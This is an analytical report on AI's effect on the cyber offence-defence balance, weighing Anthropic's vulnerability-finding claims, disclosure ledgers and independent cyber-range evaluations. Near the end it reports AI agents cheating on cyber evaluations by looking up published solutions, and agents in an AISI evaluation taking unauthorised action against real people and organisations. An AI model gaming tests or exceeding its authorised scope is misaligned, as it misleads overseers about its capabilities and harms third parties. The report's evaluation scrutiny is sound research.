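AI is more likely to weaken the advantage defenders get from the time an attack takes. Intruders often spend months exploring a network and gaining further access, which gives defenders a chance to notice them. If AI cuts those months to days, a government could prepare a cyberattack during a short war, so attackers would gain something even if defenders sped up just as much. Any stage that remains slow would still delay the whole attack.

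An attacker needs only one successful campaign. Suppose a company faces 100 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,000, the company has to cut the chance of success per attempt to 0.1% to keep the same yearly risk. But more attempts also give defenders more opportunities to trace the attackers and disrupt their equipment.

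Attackers can tolerate mistakes better than defenders can. An attacker whose program crashes can often try again, but a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights in 2024. AI would reduce this handicap if it tested patches reliably, but not if it just wrote patches nobody could trust. Lohn therefore wants developers to reward reliability at dull tasks over originality, and governments to fund live patching, which repairs a system without restarting it.

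Finally, many programs share weaknesses because programmers copy the same code. If a few AI models write most new software, they may repeat one mistake in thousands of products. Lohn thinks developers could counter this by simply instructing the models to vary their work.

### The case that attackers gain first

Guo and colleagues predict that attackers will benefit more in the short term. They start from the fact that most defensive tools also work for attackers. Even a program that installs patches automatically could install malicious software instead. But this doesn't show that attackers gain more, because defenders can also use attackers' tools.

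Their argument about delay is stronger. After writing a patch, defenders must test it, resolve conflicts with other software and distribute it, and some old systems never receive it. Attackers can use a new technique as soon as it works. A rapid improvement in AI would therefore help attackers before defenders had finished responding, even if both sides got the new model on the same day.

Guo and colleagues expect the balance to shift gradually towards defenders as AI becomes able to write and check patches, as developers give defenders early access to it, and as security proofs take less work. Such proofs have been very laborious, and the one for seL4, a small operating-system core, took specialists tens of person-years.

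Their survey of the evidence in 2025 only partly supports the prediction. Attackers were already using AI against people on a large scale, through phishing and faked voices, but most AI attacks on software had appeared only in research experiments. The survey also found no specific work on using AI to deploy patches. That gap was a concern for defenders in 2025, though engineers could start to close it.

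### Decisions that shift the balance

In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) argues that whether AI favors attackers or defenders is "not predetermined". He thinks AI had helped defenders on the whole up to then, but gives three reasons why this could change. Attackers can tolerate unreliable AI more easily than defenders can. AI that carries out whole attacks without human help could make those attacks fast enough to support an invasion. And the most capable AI is becoming expensive to run.

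The cost of AI searches matters because defenders have more programs to check. If a thorough search costs $1,000 per program (an invented figure), a company with 5,000 programs would have to spend $5 million, while an attacker could pick five and spend $5,000. Defenders' disadvantage is smaller for widely used software, since one search by its maintainers can protect every user who installs the patch. It is largest for programs that a company wrote for itself, because nobody else will pay to check them.

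Withers argues that governments and developers can influence the outcome through the research they fund and the way they deploy models. The example with 100 flaws shows how much restricted release could matter. If each side has found 10 flaws and a new model would raise that to 20, giving the model only to defenders cuts the attacker's expected zero-days from 9 to 8, while giving it to both sides raises them to 16. If each side has found 50 and the model would raise that to 90, expected zero-days fall from 25 to 5 when only defenders get the model and to 9 when both do. Restricted release leaves fewer zero-days in both cases, but general release is worse than having no model only in the first, where the search has barely begun. These figures assume that everyone installs the patches.

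### Organisations that patch late

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most debate about whether attackers or defenders gain more focuses on companies like Google. They are more worried about "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

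Many such organisations have escaped so far because attackers had better uses for their time. If a break-in takes $20,000 worth of a skilled criminal's time and brings in $5,000 on average, nobody attempts it. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same organisation becomes a worthwhile target even though its defences have not changed. These figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism that Murphy and Stone describe.

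Defenders' discoveries can also harm these organisations when they patch late, because a published patch can reveal the flaw it repairs. One of the paper's authors used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a very old model by 2026, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from their public descriptions and the history of the code.

An average can hide this, as the earlier program with 100 flaws shows if attackers learn every patched flaw from its patch. In this example, 80% of organisations install every patch at once and the other 20% have installed only 30% of them. When each side has found 50 flaws, the prompt organisations are exposed to 25 and the late ones to 60. When each side has found 90, those figures are 9 and 72. Average exposure falls by about a third, from 32 to 22, while the exposure of the late organisations rises by a fifth.

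Two attacks in 2017 show the danger of leaving known flaws unpatched. WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, struck two months after Microsoft released a patch that would have stopped it, and caused more than $4 billion in losses. At the credit agency Equifax, staff responded to a warning about a flaw within days but overlooked one old web application. Attackers entered through it two months later, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an audit had recommended that Equifax automate its patching and keep a proper inventory of its equipment.

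Neither attack needed AI, so they show that late patching is dangerous but not how much AI adds to the danger. Murphy and Stone accept that an AI system that kept track of every server could have found Equifax's forgotten application. They also expect organisations that lag behind to benefit when their suppliers make safer products. But they doubt whether an organisation that ignored an audit would buy such a system, or could find the staff to install one during a wave of attacks.

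### The precedent of fuzzers

People who expect defenders to win in the end often point to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and record which ones make it crash. A fuzzer run on the invented calendar library would probably soon try a title longer than 256 bytes. The computer scientist Barton Miller and his students named the technique in the late 1980s. Some feared that fuzzers would greatly help attackers, and attackers did use them, but fuzzing is now a routine part of defence. Since 2016, Google's OSS-Fuzz service has run fuzzers continuously on important open-source software and reported the results to maintainers.

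The comparison with AI works well for searching code before release. Defenders can run either tool on every new version, and repeated searches of the same code tend to find less each time, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument requires.

Fuzzing is a poor comparison for AI once the search for flaws is over. A fuzzer produces a crash, and turning that crash into an exploit used to take an expert, but the best AI models can do both. A fuzzer also cannot read a newly published patch and work out how to attack people who have not installed it. Withers also notes that most automated security tools have needed little computing power, unlike the most capable AI.

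The history of fuzzing also suggests that defenders may be slow to benefit from a new tool. Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read private data from servers, was found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet used for encryption. Fuzzers are good at finding that kind of flaw, and they had existed for about 25 years. Defenders gained much more than before once somebody paid to run the tools on everyone's behalf. Attackers gained too, and nobody can tell from this history which side gained more without a count of the break-ins that fuzzing enabled and prevented.

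### Size and timing

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula depends on the total number of flaws in a program, which nobody knows. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two separate catches, and the same method could work for flaws. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first team found 60% of the flaws on the second team's list, so it has probably found about 60% of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 100. If only 3 flaws appear on both lists, the total is nearer 1,000, and further searching would still favour attackers.

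This estimate fails if both teams use the same AI model, because they would search in the same way and find many of the same flaws. The program would then seem nearly free of flaws when it was not. Even an accurate total would leave the speed of patching, the number of new flaws and the length of the head start unknown, and AI is changing all three. Guo and colleagues do not say when the advantage will shift towards defenders. A developer that gives defenders a six-month head start needs measurements to know how many flaws they will have repaired by the end of it.

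## What developers report about their own models

A developer can measure a new model before anyone else, so early decisions about it often depend on the developer's own numbers. In April 2026, most of the numbers about Mythos Preview came from Carlini and colleagues, who worked for the company that built it. Outsiders could check some of their results immediately and more later that year, but still cannot check the rest.

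### The Firefox exploits

Anthropic built its best-known test from crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox 147 browser. According to the system card, the technical document released with Mythos Preview, each model received crashes in 50 categories and had to turn one into an exploit that copied a secret file, which code on a web page should never be able to do. The researchers ran five attempts from each category, or 250 in total. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times, while Opus 4.6 succeeded twice.

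Nearly all of the 181 successes used the same two bugs, whichever category the attempt started from. When the researchers removed those two bugs and repeated the test, the rate of complete success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post by the security writer Davi Ottenheimer on the blog flyingpenguin, treats this drop as the collapse of Anthropic's main result.

The drop does show that the test is weak evidence of how many of Firefox's flaws the model could exploit. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. But an attacker needs only one working exploit. A model that can pick the two best bugs from a large set and exploit them in most attempts is dangerous even if it usually fails on the rest. *Firefox 147*, an unofficial summary of the system card, also puts Mythos Preview's rate of at least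 partial success without those two bugs at 85.2%.

In April an outsider could confirm that the bugs had existed, because Mozilla had fixed them in Firefox 148 and the code from before and after the fix is public. An outsider could also test whether Opus 4.6, which was on general sale, failed as often as reported. But nobody outside Anthropic's chosen group could run Mythos Preview, and Anthropic did not publish the 181 exploits.

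### Ten full takeovers

Anthropic also runs its models against about a thousand of the open-source projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests. These projects have about 7,000 entry points, which are small programs that feed data directly into one part of the code. Each model gets one attempt at each entry point, and the researchers grade the worst crash it causes on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program).

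Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 in about 100 and level 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at levels 3 and 4. It took complete control of ten fully patched targets.

Only ten of the 7,000 attempts succeeded, but the older models had no successes, and fuzzers had already searched these projects. The practical danger depends on what the ten targets were, which Anthropic did not disclose. Taking over a small test program also doesn't prove that an attacker could reach the same code in a finished product.

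Software that detects memory errors can confirm most of these crashes automatically, so the researchers had little room to overstate their model's results. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use this check for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. In April an outsider could run the older models on the same projects to test the baseline, but could not check the ten takeovers.

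The best evidence available to outsiders was a handful of flaws that maintainers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine over the internet. Anyone who could read the code could confirm that the flaw was real. Anthropic found it in a series of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

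These patched flaws may not have been typical. Carlini and colleagues say the exploits they could discuss were the simplest ones, a claim readers also could not check. If it is true, the public examples may understate what the model can do.

The researchers also reported failures. After several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them. It also failed to write a working exploit for a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate. The company would probably have left these failures out if it only wanted to impress readers.

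The system card reports that in the first weeks of internal use, some people at Anthropic believed Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. When the company followed up, the contributions seemed to be real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Those claims were about AI research, but early enthusiasm could also have affected informal claims about security, such as the statement that the model took hours to write exploits that expert testers said would have taken them weeks.

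### From 198 reports to "thousands"

Anthropic rates the severity of each flaw as low, medium, high or critical. By April, outside contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They chose the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining findings were similar, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

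Anthropic first sent reviewers the flaws that seemed most severe, so the sample of 198 was not random. A random sample of that size would be large enough, and the true rate of agreement would then probably lie between 85% and 93%.

For example, suppose a model produces 10,000 findings. Of the 2,000 that look most serious, 95% are real, compared with 40% of the other 8,000. Reviewers who start with the serious-looking ones will report that 95% of findings are real, although only 51% of all 10,000 are.

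This problem is smaller for Anthropic's claim than for the example, because the claim was about high and critical flaws and the reviewers mostly read reports of such flaws. Applying the 89% to every crash the model had flagged would be a serious mistake. The estimate also assumes that the reviewers judged severity correctly. Anthropic was paying them, and a reviewer who sees the model's rating first may be inclined to agree with it.

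In April, outsiders could check the arithmetic and see that the claim was conditional, but they could not read the 198 reports or draw their own sample.

### What a hash commitment proves

Anthropic published its hash commitments in April so that some of its secret findings could be checked later. Suppose a researcher has written a report on the flaw in the invented calendar library. She runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one comma would produce a different string. She publishes the string and keeps the report secret.

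Nobody can work out the report from the string. After users have had time to install the patch, she publishes the report, and anyone can run it through the same formula. If the result matches the string, she must have had exactly that report when she published the string, and cannot have swapped in a more impressive one later, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

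Carlini and colleagues published 15 of these strings, covering web browser exploits, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and reports on flaws in cryptography software, among other things. In at least one case, a report and an exploit for the same flaw had separate strings, so the 15 strings represented fewer than 15 flaws, while the headline claim was about thousands.

A match proves that the developer had the document on a certain date. It doesn't prove that the flaw is severe, that a model found it without human help, or that an ordinary fuzzer would have missed it. Once the document is public, other people can investigate some of these questions, for example by running a published exploit on the old version of the software to see whether it works.

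On 22 May Anthropic extended the method to a public ledger. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each sealed document includes a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and its severity ratings at that time. If Anthropic later lowers a rating, readers can still see the original.

Anthropic takes the ledger's "date committed" from its own records, and it can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can be sure only that the document existed by the time the hash first appeared in public. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing the document. The hash then stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn, but readers may never see the document. They can count the withdrawals but can't tell which ones were embarrassing mistakes.

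### What the ledger later showed

When the ledger opened, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, began comparing the entries with other public records. In June, its researcher Garrity reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws. The FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April was missing, although Anthropic later added it. Ten other findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being disclosed.

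Anthropic updated the ledger in bulk around the end of August, and Garrity (2026) examined it in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of 2,736 entries, 202 were fixed, 245 withdrawn and 2 marked as duplicates. Maintainers had received reports of another 2,096, and the remaining 191 had not yet been reported. Garrity argued that having more withdrawals than fixes cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real.

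Withdrawals are weak evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding or learns that somebody already knew about the flaw, but also when it edits the details, because the edited document needs a new hash. The 245 withdrawn entries could therefore include many real flaws. But Anthropic also defines a real finding broadly, counting duplicates and flaws that the maintainer will probably never fix, for instance because an attacker cannot normally reach the code. Garrity also cites the curl project, where only one of five reported flaws was a vulnerability.

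Garrity found that Anthropic's summary gave 421 patched findings, while the ledger showed 202. Delay may explain some of the difference, because the company keeps each finding sealed until its disclosure window closes. It would not explain why one list contained 70 CVE numbers and another 82. Maintainers had also patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them.

By 2 November the figures were much larger. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates, meaning separate crashes or suspected flaws, counted before anyone had checked them. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had also found that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings and stopped counting them, so its total of reported flaws was lower than a month earlier. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but it also shows that the earlier totals,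 which outsiders could not have corrected, were too high.

### Who decides what is severe

VulnCheck compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the project's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If that pattern held for everything Anthropic had found, the maintainers, who know the software best, would consider many of its "thousands" of serious flaws moderate or minor.

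VulnCheck has a commercial interest here because it sells guidance on which vulnerabilities matter most. But Garrity took the ratings from Anthropic's ledger, so others can repeat the calculation. A more serious limitation is that many findings have no maintainer's rating. Maintainers usually rate a flaw when they publish a security advisory for it, and flaws with advisories may differ from the rest.

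The outside firms that Anthropic employs agree with Claude much more often. By November they had rated 1,868 of the findings in the ledger, with these results:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm gave the same rating | Firm rated it lower | Firm rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | – |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
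| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | – | 7 |

Exact agreement across the whole table is 88%, close to the 89% that Anthropic reported in April. Most findings were rated high severity, and agreement on those was nearly complete, which raised the average. For the flaws that Claude called critical, the firms agreed only 56% of the time. The April estimate of "over a thousand" critical flaws applied the overall rate to the category where it fits worst. If the later pattern held, the firms would have agreed with Claude on about 560 of every thousand flaws it called critical.

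The firms downgraded most of the critical ratings they rejected to high, so the combined share of high and critical findings was 77% by Claude's ratings and 76% by the firms'. The large disagreement is therefore between the maintainers and the other raters.

Anthropic says that many projects have their own severity rules, which Claude isn't given, so one maintainer may rate a flaw critical and another rate it low. It says the outside firms take these rules into account. If the firms did so fully, their ratings should be closer to the maintainers' than the two comparisons suggest, although the comparisons cover different sets of findings. Garrity notes that the ledger omits the scores behind each rating, such as how easily an attacker could reach the flaw. Publishing them would help show whose ratings were right.

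Maintainers can be wrong as well. A maintainer may know that almost nobody turns on the feature containing a flaw, but may not know that one hospital system depends on it. Counting the flaws that outsiders can exploit in normal installations would be a better basis for deciding whether to release a model than averaging anyone's labels.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Within a week of the announcement, Ottenheimer complained in a post that the system card's security section omitted the number of unknown flaws the model had found, a breakdown by severity, the rate of false alarms and any comparison with fuzzers or other existing tools. No company in Project Glasswing had publicly confirmed a specific finding. The figure of "thousands" appeared only in Anthropic's blog post and announcement.

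The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) made a related criticism in June in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but thought there was "something fishy" about the data, since maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". He said that Mythos was not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but one of his readers replied that Schneier could not know this either without the missing data.

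Anthropic had already given its main defence in May, when it called published flaws a "lagging indicator" of what its models could do, because coordinated disclosure keeps new flaws private for months. Any responsible company with many new discoveries would therefore have little to show at first. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, covers both open-source software and closed software that the company has permission to study. Garrity found its deadlines confusing, because in one passage Anthropic promises details as soon as a patch appears, and in another it promises to wait 45 days.

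This defence explains why Anthropic could not describe individual flaws, but not why it omitted totals. Neither a false-alarm rate nor a severity table helps attackers, and Anthropic published both later in the year while most of the flaws were still unpatched. In April, it could have published a fuller table for the 198 reports it had already reviewed and explained how it had chosen them.

The complaint about baselines is weaker, because Carlini and colleagues did compare Mythos Preview with older Claude models, though not with fuzzers or competitors' models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that no public test of exploit writing was hard enough in April to measure what the model could do. Two harder tests, *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym*, appeared within weeks. Anthropic's later system card for Mythos 5.1 reports results on both, as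 well as on the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests.

Developers can also publish the test itself. In May Anthropic released the software and data for its test of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The test used 12 real thefts from after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. In simulation, Mythos Preview reproduced all 12 and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. An outsider still needs access to Mythos Preview to repeat its score, but anyone can inspect the tasks and run other models on them.

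### Proving a flaw without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show much more than a hash while keeping the exploit secret. It lets someone prove they know a secret input that makes a public program produce a certain result. For example, a person could prove they know two numbers that add to 5 without revealing whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

For the calendar library, the secret input would be the overlong invitation. The public program would run the library on it and report whether any data spilled past the 256 bytes. A valid proof would convince everyone that such an invitation exists without showing them how to write it.

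DARPA (2021), the American military's research agency, suggested that researchers could use such proofs to convince a software maker they had found a bug without revealing so much that they lost their reward. Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth* presents a tool for proving in this way that software has a vulnerability. It is meant for cases where a company ignores a private warning and publishing the details would endanger its users.

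The main real use of a zero-knowledge proof to disclose a vulnerability so far involved quantum computers, not AI. In March 2026 Google researchers announced a way for a future quantum computer to use fewer resources to break a kind of cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that they published the proof so that others could verify the resources needed without learning the method. A public program tested their secret design for part of the attack on 9,024 random inputs and checked that it stayed within stated limits. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* calls this the first disclosure of a new vulnerability by such a proof, though Succinct sells the software that Google used.

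Within about two weeks, the security company Trail of Bits had forged a better result. According to the company's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), bugs in Google's checking program let it submit a design that broke the rules of quantum computing. The design used nearly six million of the most resource-intensive operations, but the program counted none of them. Google's original checker accepted the forged proof. Google then fixed the checker, and the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims.

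In both cases, the mathematics behind the proof correctly showed that a particular program had accepted a secret input, but that program had bugs. Computer-checked mathematical proofs have a similar weakness. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptography blog, points out that experts still have to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. A proof about a software flaw would likewise need a public checker that outsiders had examined carefully, because a real crash in an unrealistic test setup would prove very little.

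The design did not stay secret for long either. In the post *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), the Google researcher who had found the method, reports that a French researcher matched the design about two months later by combining ideas from Google's earlier papers. Gidney thinks that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, makes the solution easier to find because people know it exists, and lets criminals know whom to threaten. He concludes that researchers should publish such work openly.

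Open publication is a worse option for an unpatched flaw that attackers could use immediately, but Gidney's first two objections apply to software as well. A proof about the calendar library would normally have to name the library, and attackers with a capable model could then search it themselves. Two months is also shorter than the 90 days that maintainers may get to write a patch. A hash proves less but is safer in that it doesn't reveal which program contains the flaw.

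Neither a hash nor even a perfect proof would show whether an AI model wrote the exploit without human help or whether a cheaper tool could have done the same.

### Inspection by someone outsiders trust

An inspector with access to the secret documents could answer more of these questions. Anthropic already uses six outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw they review and write a report for the software's maintainer. The firms are independent enough to reject about 6% of the findings they review, but Anthropic hires them and decides what to send them.

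Academics have provided a more independent check. Anthropic ran *ExploitBench* on its own models, then gave the results and full transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. They could confirm the scores without publishing a restricted model's exploits, but they still depended on Anthropic to run the test honestly.

The companies in Project Glasswing could also provide evidence about the model, since they used it on their own software. In April they mostly gave general endorsements. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic revised its terms in May so that the companies could share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, under the usual disclosure rules. Before that, their silence about specific flaws was poor evidence that the model had found nothing.

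The hash ledger would make a proper inspection easier. A regulator or university could choose 200 of the 7,349 entries at random and ask Anthropic for the sealed documents. Anthropic could not replace weak reports with strong ones, because the hashes would no longer match. The inspectors could test whether each flaw was real and rate its severity without seeing Claude's rating, then publish only the totals. The ledger contains only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so the inspectors would need a second random sample from the 37,966 candidates to estimate how many false alarms the model produces.

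## Tests by outside evaluators

The most useful outside check on Mythos Preview in April 2026 came from AISI, a British government body. Anthropic gave AISI access to the model before launch, and AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* soon after the announcement. AISI wrote and ran the tests itself, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic for the scores.

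### The April results

AISI grades its capture-the-flag tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them, and the expert level means ten or more years in cybersecurity. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at these tasks 73% of the time.

These tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion links dozens of actions across many computers. AISI therefore built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking full control requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

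AISI explained why the range is easier to attack than a real network. The model started with access to the network, although getting in can be a hard part of an attack. No security staff or defensive software tried to stop it. It also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could use methods that a real company might notice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on national access to AI, cites a remark by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

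AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Ten attempts is also a very small sample. If a model succeeds 3 times in 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A few weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this as a sign that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. That may be right, but a difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be luck.

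An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%. The chance is lower if defenders notice a failed attempt and lock the attacker out.

### What a failed test shows

Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the range with ordinary computers.

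In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in development. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Epoch AI identifies it as the version that members of Project Glasswing had received on 7 April. The failure AISI reported in April therefore came from a weaker version than the one some companies were already using.

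A failed test shows only that a particular version of a model did not succeed with the computing power, software and number of attempts it had. Changing any of these can turn a failure into a success. AISI stopped each attempt at the ranges after 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached that limit, and AISI expected them to improve further with more tokens.

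The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

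AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in these estimates. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt. The test could therefore show that the model was well ahead of the earlier trend, but not how far ahead.

A model's hacking ability also depends on the software around it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a September 2026 test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen gave 18 models an attack machine but no supporting software. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and came 15th, while Claude Mythos scored 80 and came first. When Booz Allen then gave Sonnet 5 a harness, a program that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos. Anyone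 who used the original ranking to decide which models were safe to release would have underestimated Sonnet 5.

A pass can mislead as well, because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) shows how cheating can inflate a score. A team of AI agents seemed to have captured 19 of 27 flags in a commercial practice network, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 flags. A score is a reliable lower bound on ability only if someone has read the record of what the model did.

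### Combining the benchmarks

No single test covers everything a model can do, so Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index in June 2026. Such indexes use the available scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so two models can be compared even if they were not tested on all the same benchmarks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses a similar method and publishes its scale. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. Suppose a model solves half of a benchmark's 40 equally difficult tasks, so its odds are 1 to 1. A model that scores 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 36. Another 400 points raises the odds to 100 to 1, but the model can solve only about four more tasks because the benchmark has only 40.

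Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score near the maximum, did not show Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. Faulty questions make the problem worse. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, where models try to crash programs through known flaws, had descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw. A model that scored 95% there might have had no room to improve. *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym* were still hard enough to separate the two models.

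On the combined index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, AI would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The index is less independent than it looks, because many of its scores come from developers' own documents, including OpenAI's results on its private ranges. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from *ExploitBench*, *ExploitGym*, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's test of attacks on smart contracts. Anthropic helped produce the model's scores on all of these except AISI's ranges. AISI's results also show Mythos Preview ahead, so the lead is unlikely to be invented, but they come from only two simulated networks.

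### Newer models and harder targets

The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware in which nobody has planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to how well a model will do. The zeros in the last row are again only a lower bound. On Irregular's separate test of complete attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time. Epoch AI lists 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Mythos 5 on the same test, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that different developers' figures are comparable. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous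 for general release in April, was well behind the best model by September.

Booz Allen's test also addressed two of the gaps AISI had described. The models attacked a defended company network, and in the harder version they had to break in from outside without a password. Only Claude Mythos broke in this way and then took control of the network. Given a stolen employee password, it took control on every attempt. Booz Allen based the scores on network records, not on the models' own reports.

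This is better evidence about defended systems than AISI had in April, but it comes from Booz Allen, which was selling a product against AI attacks and announced that product alongside the results. Its report is also confusing about the most realistic task, finding an unknown flaw in a large, widely used piece of software. The report gives all nine models a score of zero, but also says that Mythos understood the flaw well enough to exploit it. The Next Web suggests that the zero applies only to the scoring.

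More realistic tests can endanger people outside the test. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

Tests of attack alone cannot show whether defenders with the same AI would have kept the attacker out. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 15-minute matches in which both sides used Claude Sonnet 4. The two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each had one agent to protect its own machine and another to break into the opponent's. A team lost points if its machine's services stopped working.

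With two teams per match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence:

| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the other team's machine | 13 | 28% |
| Defence: repairing at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Defence: repairing a flaw and keeping all services running | 11 | 24% |
| Defence: the same, and no intruder gets in | 7 | 15% |

Defenders did almost twice as well as attackers when repairing one flaw counted as success, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But many defending agents also changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and disrupted the machine's services. When the researchers required defenders to keep all services running, their apparent advantage disappeared. Attackers did slightly better under both stricter definitions of a successful defense, by margins that chance could explain.

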